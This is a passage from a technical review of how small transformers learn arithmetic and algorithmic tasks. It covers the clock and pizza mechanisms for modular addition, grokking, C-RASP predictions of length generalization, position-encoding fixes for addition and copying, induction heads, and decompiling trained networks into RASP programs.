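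They also replaced parts of the network with formulas. Of the 512 units in the MLP, 433 closely followed a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Substituting these expressions for the units' outputs raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the network still works when the proposed calculation replaces the real one.

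### What happens before the test score rises

The circle method takes shape long before test accuracy rises, so grokking is less sudden than it looks. Nanda and colleagues tracked the method's development with two measures. The restricted loss is the model's loss when its scores keep only the five frequencies it uses at the end of training. The excluded loss is its loss on the training questions when those frequencies are removed. A model that has only memorized the training answers should hardly need them.

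For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, as it would if the model were memorizing. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. During this period, the model was coming to rely on the circle method even for questions it had memorized. Test performance improved suddenly only in the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, when the model lost its remaining memorized answers.

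Nanda and colleagues attribute this clean-up to weight decay, which keeps shrinking all the weights during training. The circle method solves the task with smaller weights than memorization needs. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without any form of regularization (pressure towards simpler solutions) it didn't happen. When the training set was large enough, training and test losses fell together, so the delay is not essential to the algorithm. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) also found that networks that grokked and networks that improved steadily learned the same kind of waves.

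The role of weight decay may depend on the set-up. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks without attention on 75% of the sums modulo 23. These networks also memorized first and then generalized, but their weights were still growing when the test loss began to drop. In the 2023 transformer, the weights were already shrinking while the circle method formed.

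He and colleagues also explain how a network's random starting weights largely determine which frequencies it ends up using. At the start of training, each unit's weights contain a little of every frequency. A frequency grows fastest if it starts strong and its waves in the unit's input and output weights are already well aligned. Growth speeds up over time, so one frequency soon dominates the unit, and weight decay later removes the rest.

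### Clock and pizza

The method described so far is called the clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that similar networks often add in another way. It compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the clock. In the other, every attention weight was fixed, so attention could add the two numbers' vectors but not multiply them.

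The second network also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between the two points:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs whose sums have the same remainder have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. With a modulus of 7, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies 0.62 from the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 2, whose sum also has remainder 1, lies on the same line, 0.22 from the centre on the other side. The network finds the answer by determining which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices, which gives the algorithm its name.

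This takes absolute values but no multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t. With t = w(a+b)/2, the network gets from half the angle to the full one. An MLP can build absolute values easily from ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor makes the method weak when two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle. Their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet, and every candidate scores close to zero.

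Zhong and colleagues also used this factor to tell the methods apart. The right answer's score depends on the difference between the two numbers in the pizza method, but not in the clock. They divided how much this score varied among questions with the same difference by how much it varied among all questions. The ratio was 0.17 in the network with fixed attention, so the difference largely determined the score there, and 0.85 in the ordinary transformer.

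The researchers then kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network at a time. The network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers being added, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network answered 33% of questions correctly with one circle and 91% with three. Different circles place different pairs of numbers opposite each other, so one circle can help with pairs that another gets wrong.

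Another test used gradients, which measure how a small change to each number's vector affects the score. In the pizza algorithm, only the sum of the two vectors matters, so changing either one has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other vector's position. The gradients for the two vectors were almost identical in the fixed-attention network but not in the ordinary transformer, which rules out the clock algorithm for the fixed-attention network.

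Zhong and colleagues could shift networks from one method to the other by changing the mix of fixed and ordinary attention. More ordinary attention made the clock more likely, but wider networks needed more of it before they switched. Some networks seemed to use both methods, on different circles.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain. The clock is a well-tested account of particular networks, but not of every transformer that learns modular addition.

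### One algorithm or several?

Later work has looked for a description that covers more of these networks. He and colleagues did so for wide networks without attention. They showed that a single unit contributes

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b−c)) + noise]

where the noise depends on the unit's phase, which is how far its wave is shifted. The first factor resembles the one in the pizza. In a wide network, the phases within each frequency are spread evenly, so the noise cancels out. If all frequencies are present in equal strength, the total score is proportional to −1 for most candidates. Being a + b adds p/2 to a candidate's score, where p is the modulus, and being 2a or 2b adds p/4 each.

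For 3 + 5 with a modulus of 7, the right answer, 1, scores 2.5. The pizza algorithm's weakness still raises the scores of two wrong answers, 6 (from 3 + 3) and 3 (from 5 + 5), but only to 0.75. All the other candidates score −1.

This calculation assumes that each unit squares its input, whereas the trained networks used ReLU. To justify the substitution, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with other functions after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring or absolute values, but fell to 3.6%, about chance level, with cubing. The network evidently relies on the part of ReLU that treats x and −x alike.

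*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm for all such networks. The clock and the pizza can count as one algorithm or two, depending on how detailed the description is. Both turn numbers into angles and compare the sum with each candidate answer, but they differ in how they combine the angles and in which inputs they handle poorly.

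Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to measure such similarity without first describing the algorithms. To compare two networks, they alter parts of one that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the activations of the altered versions resemble each other more than they resemble those of the other network. They tested this on transformers they built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. The transformers used six methods, four based on sorting the list and two on counting. The average similarity was 0.43 between networks with different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

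A good fit to one formula isn't enough to identify the method a network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested networks trained with several learning rules on sums modulo 31. The clock's waves explained 81% of the variance in artificial pizza scores, and vice versa. The evidence from the trained networks counts against the pizza. Adding its waves to the clock's improved the fit by at most 0.12 percentage points, and the scores hardly depended on the difference between the two numbers.

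### The dispute over shuffles

Researchers disagreed more sharply about networks that combine two shuffles of five objects into one. A transformer repeats this step when it tracks shuffles by combining them in pairs. Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, which gives 14,400 ordered pairs to combine. Most of these networks had one hidden layer of ReLU units and no attention.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a generalization of the clock. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle g by a matrix ρ(g), a square grid of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and gives each candidate c the score

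trace(ρ(a)·ρ(b)·ρ(c)⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the clock's score doubled. For the matrices that their main network mostly used, the trace is the number of objects that a shuffle leaves in place, minus 1. If c is right, undoing it after a and b returns all five objects to their places, and the score is 4. A wrong candidate returns at most three, for a score of 2.

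In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, scores of this kind from two sets of matrices explained 85% of the variance in the output. Removing the part of the hidden layer that corresponded to the product of the main matrices destroyed the network's performance. Networks trained from different random starts learned different sets of matrices, so Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks share a general method but differ in its details.

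In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of tracking whether a shuffle is even or odd. They found units that respond to cosets, which here are sets of shuffles that send a particular object to a particular place.

One such unit might test whether the combined shuffle takes the object in place 1 to place 5. It does so only if the place where the first shuffle puts that object is the same place from which the second shuffle takes an object to place 5. The unit gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle and the same values with opposite signs for the other. The two values add up to zero exactly when the places match, so a nonzero sum rules out every candidate shuffle that takes the object in place 1 to place 5. ReLU turns negative sums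 into zero, but a second unit with all signs reversed can detect those. Together, units for all 25 combinations of start and end places rule out every shuffle except the right one.

Both accounts predict much the same output, because the number of objects that return to their places equals the number that a candidate and the right answer send to the same place. The fit to the output scores therefore couldn't show which account was correct.

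Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks for shuffles of five objects and 100 for six. More than 99% of the hidden units gave more uniform values within the cosets of some group of shuffles than across all shuffles. Reversing the signs of the contributions from one of the two input shuffles cut accuracy to 0%, but reversing them for both left it at 100%, as expected if the output depends only on whether the two contributions sum to zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which the matrix account did not predict.

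Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both sides had described real properties of the units but missed how the units work together. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. For five objects, the simplest such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each place. Projecting these vectors onto one direction gives five values like the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 above. The values depend only on where one object goes, so they are constant on cosets, and they are also weighted sums of the matrix entries. In a complete circuit, all 25 units use the same direction.

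The number of units required also explains why the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. The set they learned more often needs 25 units, while the other needs at least 100.

Wu and colleagues doubted that the earlier interventions could settle the matter. They repeated them on a network for which the coset account could not be right and got similar results. They therefore used a stricter test, which requires an explanation to yield a proof of the network's accuracy. They built an idealized network from the explanation and calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from it. If the right answer leads in the idealized network by more than this difference, the real network must also get it right. A good explanation makes this proof faster than trying every question.

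A proof based on their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, and took about a third as long as checking every question. The proof they built from the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. The coset account could still be true, because a weak guarantee can also come from a clumsy proof. Their explanation gave no useful guarantee for about half the networks, and many of those used several directions or lacked some of the units.

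### A table with no new rows

These networks learned exact methods that nobody had programmed, and they filled in thousands of answers missing from their training data. But the tests used only numbers and shuffles that had appeared in training. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), for example, a network trains on 40% of the table for combining shuffles of five objects, and the other 8,640 entries are all new combinations of shuffles from the training data.

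The 2023 transformer has a separate learned vector for each number from 0 to 112 and always reads two numbers. It has no vector for 113, and nothing in its training would teach it to add a third number, so its success is not evidence of length generalization. The circle is not unique to transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports similar waves in recurrent networks trained on modular addition, and researchers have also found trigonometric codes for numbers in large language models. Ordinary addition of long numbers also requires the network to carry digits across a sum that can be longer than any in training.

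## Which tasks carry over to longer inputs (from 2023)

Transformers trained from scratch usually fail to add, copy or compute parity on inputs longer than those they were trained on, but their counting generalizes easily to longer inputs. Neither the Chomsky hierarchy nor the circuit class TC0, which contains all of these tasks, explains this difference. Researchers could predict it better using small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

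### Programs for a transformer

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed the language RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). A RASP program turns one sequence into another of the same length. It has no loops whose number of rounds depends on the input, just as a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The operation "select" compares a value at each position with a value at every other position and records which pairs match. "Aggregate" then gives each position the average of the values it selected. Together they do the work of an attention head. Two lines reverse a string:

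opposite = select(position, length − 1 − position, equal)

reversed = aggregate(opposite, symbol)

When a program reverses "hey", position 0 selects position 2 and receives a y, and the full output is "yeh". Another operation counts how many positions each position selects. If every position selects those with the same letter, "hello" gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. A program can also apply any function to the values at a single position, as an MLP does.

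This freedom makes parity easy, because a program can count the 1s and take the remainder after division by 2. A RASP program for a task therefore suggests that a transformer can express a solution, not that training will find it. Zhou and colleagues defined a stricter version, RASP-L, to describe what transformers can learn. In RASP-L, ordinary values must be whole numbers that fit in 8 bits. A program can compare positions or move one step from a position, but it can't add two positions or halve one. Each position can use only itself and earlier positions, as in language models.

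Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to handle longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must exist, and the training examples must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits only them. They tested the conjecture with exact match:

| Task | Short RASP-L program | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
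|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | 60 | Nearly perfect up to 150 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | 10 | About 50% at length 60 |
| Copying without repeated symbols | Yes | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Copying strings of two symbols | No | 40 | Failure at 50 |
| Addition | No | 45 | About 0% |
| Parity | No | 45 | About 0% |

The two copying tasks differ only in whether symbols repeat. Without repeats, the network can find the latest copied symbol in the source and output whatever follows it there, a procedure known as an induction head. When a string contains only a's and b's, the latest symbol occurs in many places, so the network has to use exact positions instead.

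Variety in the training data also mattered, since counting did not carry over at all when every training sequence had the same length. Zhou and colleagues tested whether trained counting models followed the expected program by feeding them random sequences. The models almost always added 1 to the latest number, as the program does, but those trained on shorter sequences did not reliably stop at the upper limit.

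### Hints and reversed digits

Addition is hard to write in RASP-L for two reasons. The program has to match digits with the same place value, such as the 4 and the 7 in 54 + 37 = 91, which requires arithmetic on positions. Carries also move from right to left, while the model generates the answer from left to right.

Index hints remove the first obstacle by labelling the digits, as in a5b4 + a3b7 = a9b1, so the network can find matching digits by looking up a letter. Writing the answer backwards, as b1a9, removes the second, because the network can then work out each carry from the previous pair of digits and the answer digit it wrote for them. There is a carry if the pair adds up to more than 9, or if it adds up to exactly 9 and the network wrote a 0, which means a carry came in from further back. Otherwise there is none.

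Zhou and colleagues tested this on 50-digit problems with the longest possible chains of carries, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. With hints, most runs were perfect on reversed answers once the training problems had more than 40 digits, but no run succeeded with answers in normal order. A RASP-L program for normal order exists, but it is much longer. Random numbers also rarely produce long chains of carries, so a rule that uses only the next few digits fits nearly all the training examples. With more long-chain examples in training, the models learned to add long numbers in normal order too. Hints also helped with parity, provided the model wrote out the running parity.

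### C-RASP

RASP-L was too informal for proofs. For example, its rules forbid comparing the results of two separate counts, yet one of the published programs does this to decide whether 1s outnumber 0s. In 2024, Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced C-RASP, a language with precise rules built around counting. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended C-RASP and linked it to learning.

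A C-RASP program is a fixed list of lines. Each line gives every position either a truth value or a whole number, based only on the symbols up to that position. A line can do one of the following:

- test which symbol is at the position
- combine earlier truth values with "and" or "not"
- count the positions so far at which an earlier line is true
- add or subtract counts, or choose between two counts according to a truth value
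- compare two counts

The program accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position. A wider version, meant for transformers with position encodings, can also look a fixed distance back and test whether a position is, say, even. The program for majority, the task of deciding whether 1s outnumber 0s, needs no such tests:

ones = number of positions so far with a 1

zeros = number of positions so far with a 0

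majority = (zeros + 1 ≤ ones)

On the string 01101, it gives:

| Symbol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| zeros | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| majority | false | false | true | false | true |

A transformer can do the same with shares instead of counts. The MLP then needs a single threshold, where the two shares are equal, and this threshold is the same at every input length.

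No C-RASP program computes parity. Strings of only 1s show why this holds for programs without position tests. As such a string grows, the count of 1s rises by one per symbol and the count of 0s stays at zero. A comparison between counts that grow at steady rates eventually stays true or stays false. Any count based on that comparison then also grows at a steady rate, so every later comparison settles too. Beyond some length the program's answer no longer changes, but parity changes with every added 1. Testing for even positions solves parity for strings of only 1s, but not for strings that also contain 0s. Huang and colleagues proved that the wider version of C-RASP can't compute parity either.

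Copying fails for a different reason. When a C-RASP program moves from the source string to the copy, it keeps only its counts and perhaps a few recent symbols. For a string of 1,000 symbols, ten counts take up about 10 bits each, or 100 bits in total. A random string of 1,000 a's and b's contains 1,000 bits, so the counts can't determine the copy. A program with more lines can keep more counts, but it still fails on long enough strings, because the size of each count grows only with the logarithm of the length. A C-RASP program can't add two long numbers for the same reason.

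When a symbol occurs several times, the wider version of C-RASP can find what followed the first occurrence but not what followed the last, according to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025). A program can recognize the first occurrence because the symbol's count is 1 there. To recognize the last occurrence by counting, it would have to compare the count there with the count at a later position, but C-RASP can compare counts only at the same position.

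### What an ideal learner would find

Huang and colleagues connected these programs to learning through an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner considers all transformers that can take n tokens and are correct on every input of up to n/2 tokens, then picks one with nearly the lowest complexity score. The score rises with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention that depends on position alone.

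The paper proves that if a task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n once n is large enough. The program puts an upper limit on the score, and only finitely many algorithms fit under that limit. Every wrong algorithm fails on some input, and the learner discards it once n/2 reaches the length of that input. For copying and addition, by contrast, the score has to keep rising as inputs get longer.

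Unlike this learner, real training uses only a sample of the inputs and may not find the simplest solution. The theorem also covers only transformers with a learned vector for each position or with no position encoding. Huang and colleagues therefore tested its predictions on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, training on lengths up to 50 and testing on lengths from 101 to 150. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers succeeded on the 13 and failed on the four, and the results on the algorithmic tasks also matched the predictions. Circuit classes predicted the results much less accurately. The researchers chose the training settings by performance on lengths up to 100, so the successes show what transformers can achieve with suitable settings rather than what they achieve in a typical run.

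### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem doesn't give the required size of n, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no general procedure can compute it. Suppose a learner is given only a maximum size for the correct program. Two programs within that limit may agree on all short strings and first differ on a very long one, so the training strings have to be at least that long. For programs with two levels of counting, which correspond to two-layer transformers, this length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size.

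The proof turns equations into strings. The string

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

A string with two x's, three y's and six z's can represent 2 · 3 = 6. A C-RASP program can check by counting that each block of z's or Z's is as long as the block of x's. By joining such strings, Yang and colleagues built, for any equation with whole-number coefficients, a program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. If the required length were computable, one could decide whether the equation has a solution by trying every string up to that length. Yuri Matiyasevich had already proved that no procedure can decide this for all equations, so the required length is not computable.

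This describes the worst case, and particular tasks can be far easier. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that a learner restricted to programs with one level of counting can identify majority from fairly short strings. The length of these strings grows only with the square of the largest constant allowed in the program.

If a transformer also rounds numbers to a fixed precision inside attention, the required length can be computed, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Such transformers can count only up to a fixed limit. With 20-bit numbers, for example, a transformer can test whether a string contains at least 2²⁰ (about a million) a's. It gives different answers from a network that rejects everything only on strings with at least that many a's.

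### Which regular languages carry over

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program without position tests. It rejects every automaton that keeps cycling through different states when the same input is repeated. This excludes parity, the ring of five positions and the cup shuffles.

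Some automata without such cycles fail too. In one pair of similar-looking languages, strings are made of blocks in any order, with the blocks ab and bbaa in the first language and ab and aabb in the second. In both, a program can track the number of a's minus the number of b's.

In the second language, this difference is 1 after an initial a, when either symbol may follow, and again after aab, when only b may follow. To distinguish these cases, the program must determine whether the difference was last 0 or last 2, which it can't do from its counts. In the first language, the difference is −1 after b and again after bba, but a difference that falls from 0 to −1 must always go on to −2. The program can count the falls from 0 to −1 and the falls from −1 to −2. When the difference is −1, these counts are equal only if it is on its way back up. Only the first language therefore has a C-RASP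 program. A program that could look at the previous symbol would handle both languages, so this prediction applies only to transformers without position encodings.

The researchers tested such transformers on 125 regular languages, with separators between symbols so that the network couldn't read the state off the latest symbol. They trained on lengths up to 50 and tested on lengths up to 500. The best runs stayed nearly perfect well beyond length 50 on languages with a C-RASP program, while accuracy on the others collapsed soon after that length. For each language, they tried up to 1,000 random seeds to find five that were perfect at the training lengths, and they picked the network size by accuracy on the longest test strings. The results therefore show what training can reach under favourable conditions.

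### Building the task into the positions

Index hints avoid the limits of C-RASP, which assumes a fixed alphabet, by adding new symbols as numbers get longer. Kraus and colleagues explain the hints' success with an extension called C\*-RASP, which has an unlimited supply of symbols and can test whether two of them match. But the model has to generate the hints along with the digits, which doubles the length of the answer. Several later designs put the same information into the position encoding instead.

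McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, restarted the position count at the beginning of each number. They wrote all numbers backwards, so every ones digit got the same position, every tens digit the next, and so on. In training, the count started anywhere from 1 to 100, which exposed the network to positions up to about 120 even though the numbers had at most 20 digits. With these "Abacus embeddings", average accuracy was 92.9% on numbers longer than those in training, up to 100 digits, and 99.1% in a transformer that also reuses its layers. The software has to identify which tokens are digits and where each number starts, and the designer has to set the range of starting positions.

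Position coupling, which Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, developed independently, works in a similar way but also sets the positions of the answer's digits explicitly. In

653 + 049 = 2070

where the answer 0702 is written backwards, the 3, the 9 and the 2 all share one position number. After training on numbers of up to 30 digits, one-layer transformers reached a median accuracy above 95% on 200 digits, the longest numbers the set-up allowed. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70. Extra layers brought no clear benefit, and six-layer models did slightly worse. The designer has to specify which tokens belong together and the largest position. Cho and colleagues also padded the numbers with zeros to equal length, and one-layer models did much worse without the padding and the reversed answer.

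These networks learn to add digits and handle carries, but the designer has already matched the digits for them. Their success doesn't contradict the C-RASP prediction for addition, because that prediction assumes position encodings that contain no information about the task.

Copying strings with many repeats is still hard for large language models. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proposes a two-dimensional position encoding as a remedy. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5 to copy 300 b's and got back 79,984 characters. Identical symbols have identical value vectors, so shifting attention among them doesn't change the result. Guo and colleagues proved that, with some kinds of position encoding, adding another b eventually stops changing the network's prediction because of rounding. A network that is still copying b's at that point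 can't stop at the right length.

The remedy is to rotate the value vectors by an angle that depends on position. Each head in the first layer attends to the marker at the start of the source or of the copy, and the rotation of the value it receives indicates the distance from that marker. The rotations repeat every 5, 7, 11 or 13 positions, depending on the head, so each head gives only the remainder when the distance is divided by its period. At distance 100 the remainders are 0, 2, 1 and 9, and at distance 101 they are 1, 3, 2 and 10. To find the next symbol, the second layer attends to the source position whose remainders are all one step further on. If that position holds the end marker, the network stops.

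Guo and colleagues trained two-layer networks of this kind to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. The networks made no errors at any length tested in that range. Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, they correctly copied 98.0% of random strings and 99.8% of single-letter strings, which repeat one letter throughout. Six-layer transformers with standard position encodings, or with none, averaged less than 26% on single-letter strings near the training limit. A network that rotated the queries and keys with the same periods, instead of the values, scored 0% at 2,000 letters. On single-letter strings, it got every letter right but failed to stop.

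The four remainders identify a position only up to 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005, after which they repeat. Accuracy on random strings dropped sharply just beyond that length, which is good evidence that the networks relied on the remainders. The method needs markers at the start and end of the source and at the start of the copy. The designer must also choose periods whose product exceeds the length of the longest string. Adding a period of 17 would distinguish 85,085 positions.

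## Programs recovered from transformers that copy, sort and count (from 2023)

C-RASP predicts well which tasks transformers can generalize to longer inputs, but a correct prediction doesn't show whether a trained transformer runs the short program that the theory suggests or reaches the same answers in another way. To find out, researchers have tried to extract programs from the weights. They already had one candidate, a short copying procedure that occurs in many language models.

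### The induction head

Transformers can copy strings that have no repeated tokens by using an induction head, an attention head that outputs the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works with an attention head in an earlier layer. The earlier head adds to each position the identity of the token before it. The induction head then attends to a position where this stored token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position.

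Suppose a network has to copy the string cadb and has written two symbols so far. The slash separates the original from the copy.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | c | a | d | b | / | c | a |
| Stored by the earlier head | start | c | a | d | b | / | c |

The current token is the "a" at position 7. Only position 3 stores an "a", so the induction head copies the "d" from there, which is the next symbol of the copy. The rule works for any symbols, including pairs that never occurred in training. It needs two steps of attention, and Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

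To identify induction heads in larger models, researchers used a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and must make the model more likely to predict that token. Because the tokens are random, memorized word pairs can't produce this behaviour.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to predict later ones. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Most of it appeared in a short phase early in training, just as the induction heads formed. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language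 Models* (2025) reports a direct test on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the input length.

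### Networks built to be readable

*Tracr* (2023), by Lindner and colleagues, describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Because researchers know which program a compiled network runs, they can check whether an interpretability method finds it. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) describes an attempt to train a model to translate compiled weights back into RASP. Compiled networks are simpler and tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on trained networks.

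In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers that can be converted into Python programs with the same outputs. They restricted the network so that every part corresponds to a piece of code. The residual stream holds separate named variables, and each MLP acts as a lookup table. In the basic design, each attention head reads fixed variables and copies a value from exactly one position. Early in training, a head can use a mixture of variables, but the procedure gradually narrows the mixture to one. On a small task with letters and numbers, the extracted program implemented an induction head.

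A readable program can still be wrong. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) showed this with the same design. One program, which had to label each number in a list with how often it occurs, made no errors on the sampled test but answered 6 at every position when given seven 4s. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but had no label for 7, because no training example had required one. Lee and colleagues then added examples with larger counts and retrained the network five times. All five networks were correct on all 335,922 possible lists of up to seven numbers drawn from six values.

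Forcing a network to pick one option instead of mixing several can also make it much less accurate. During training on addition, one network got 90.5% of complete answers right while it could still mix options, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2% right.

The Discrete Transformer, which Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, introduced, handles ordinary numbers instead of a fixed set of categories. Its attention heads only fetch numbers from other positions, and its small MLPs usually combine two numbers at a time. A search program then looks for a formula that matches each MLP. For the parity of the last two bits, x and y, the extracted code simplifies to

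x + y − 2xy

which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. Zhang and colleagues could also influence which method the network learned. It normally found the larger of two numbers by arithmetic, but without MLPs it learned an attention head that picks out the larger one. This readability has a cost, since tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows.

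### Rewriting an ordinary transformer

Both approaches change the network, so they can't show what a standard transformer learns. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) developed a method for transformers trained in the ordinary way. Xinting Huang had also led the earlier work connecting C-RASP to learning.

The method first rewrites the whole network as a program in a version of RASP that uses softmax attention. In the first layer, the vector at position i is the sum of a symbol part and a position part, E·tᵢ + P·pᵢ. Here tᵢ and pᵢ are lists of zeros with a single 1 that marks the symbol or the position, and E and P are the network's learned tables. If M combines a head's query and key weights, the attention score is

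score(i, j) = (E·tᵢ + P·pᵢ)ᵀ M (E·tⱼ + P·pⱼ)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, one each for symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. The first is tᵢᵀ(EᵀME)tⱼ. The matrix EᵀME has one row and one column per symbol, so a researcher can look up how strongly an a attends to a b without having to interpret the network's own vectors, whose individual entries usually mean nothing to a reader.

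The same expansion works for later layers, but the program grows quickly. A network with one layer and four heads becomes a 56-line program. Each additional layer of this kind multiplies the number of variables by ten, and each head needs a line for every pair of variables. With four layers, the program has 16,201,616 lines.

The second step prunes the program with causal interventions. For each connection between two parts of the network, the method learns whether it can replace the signal with a constant, which carries no information about the input. It removes as many connections as it can while keeping the output close to the original. To avoid writing out a program with millions of lines, it first prunes connections between whole components and then expands only those that remain.

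The third step tries to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple operations from a list, such as "same symbol", "one position earlier" or "keep only the largest entry". If nothing on the list fits, the method simplifies a matrix by pushing its entries towards zero and whole numbers, and describes an MLP by showing which inputs lead to which outputs.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the pruned program makes the same prediction as the network, at every position that counts in training, on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 symbols. The networks were trained only on inputs of up to 50 symbols, so the program also has to match their behaviour on longer ones, including their mistakes. The threshold applies to pruning. The later replacements sometimes lower agreement further, and two of the published programs ended at 80% and 86%.

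### Four recovered programs

The shortest of the four finds the **most frequent character** in a string. With descriptive names, it reads:

shares = average of the symbols at all positions so far

scores = shares, ignoring special markers

prediction = softmax(scores)

For "banana", the letter a has the largest share, so it gets the highest score. Huang and colleagues recovered this program from a one-layer network and from a four-layer network whose full translation had more than 16 million lines. They also trained the one-layer network with ten random seeds and recovered the same program each time.

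The program for **copying without repeats** is the induction head from the table:

previous = symbol one position earlier

next = symbol at the position where "previous" equals the present symbol

scores = next, plus a small preference for the end marker

Special rules make the separator retrieve the first symbol, and the network outputs the end marker when no other symbol has a high score. Zhou and colleagues had proposed that transformers copy such strings this way, and the decompiled program shows that a trained network does.

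When single symbols may repeat but pairs may not, the network has to match two symbols at once. Partway through training, one network compared the current and previous symbols separately and added the scores. By the end of training, its MLP combined three neighbouring symbols into a single code, which attention then compared. The network was almost perfect at both points, so the change could not be detected from its accuracy.

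For **sorting**, the input 10, 15, 4, 9 should produce 4, 9, 10, 15. The separator attends mainly to the smallest number, 4. Each number then attends most strongly to numbers slightly larger than itself, so 9 gives more weight to 10 than to 15. An MLP keeps only the number with the most weight. No number is larger than 15, so its attention spreads out, and the MLP turns this spread into the end marker.

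This sorting network has a single layer and made no errors on lists of 51 to 150 numbers. One layer can therefore be enough, although the one-layer networks of Gatmiry and colleagues failed on longer lists. The program recovered from the sorting network sorts only about 90% of lists correctly, so it does not fully explain the network's behaviour.

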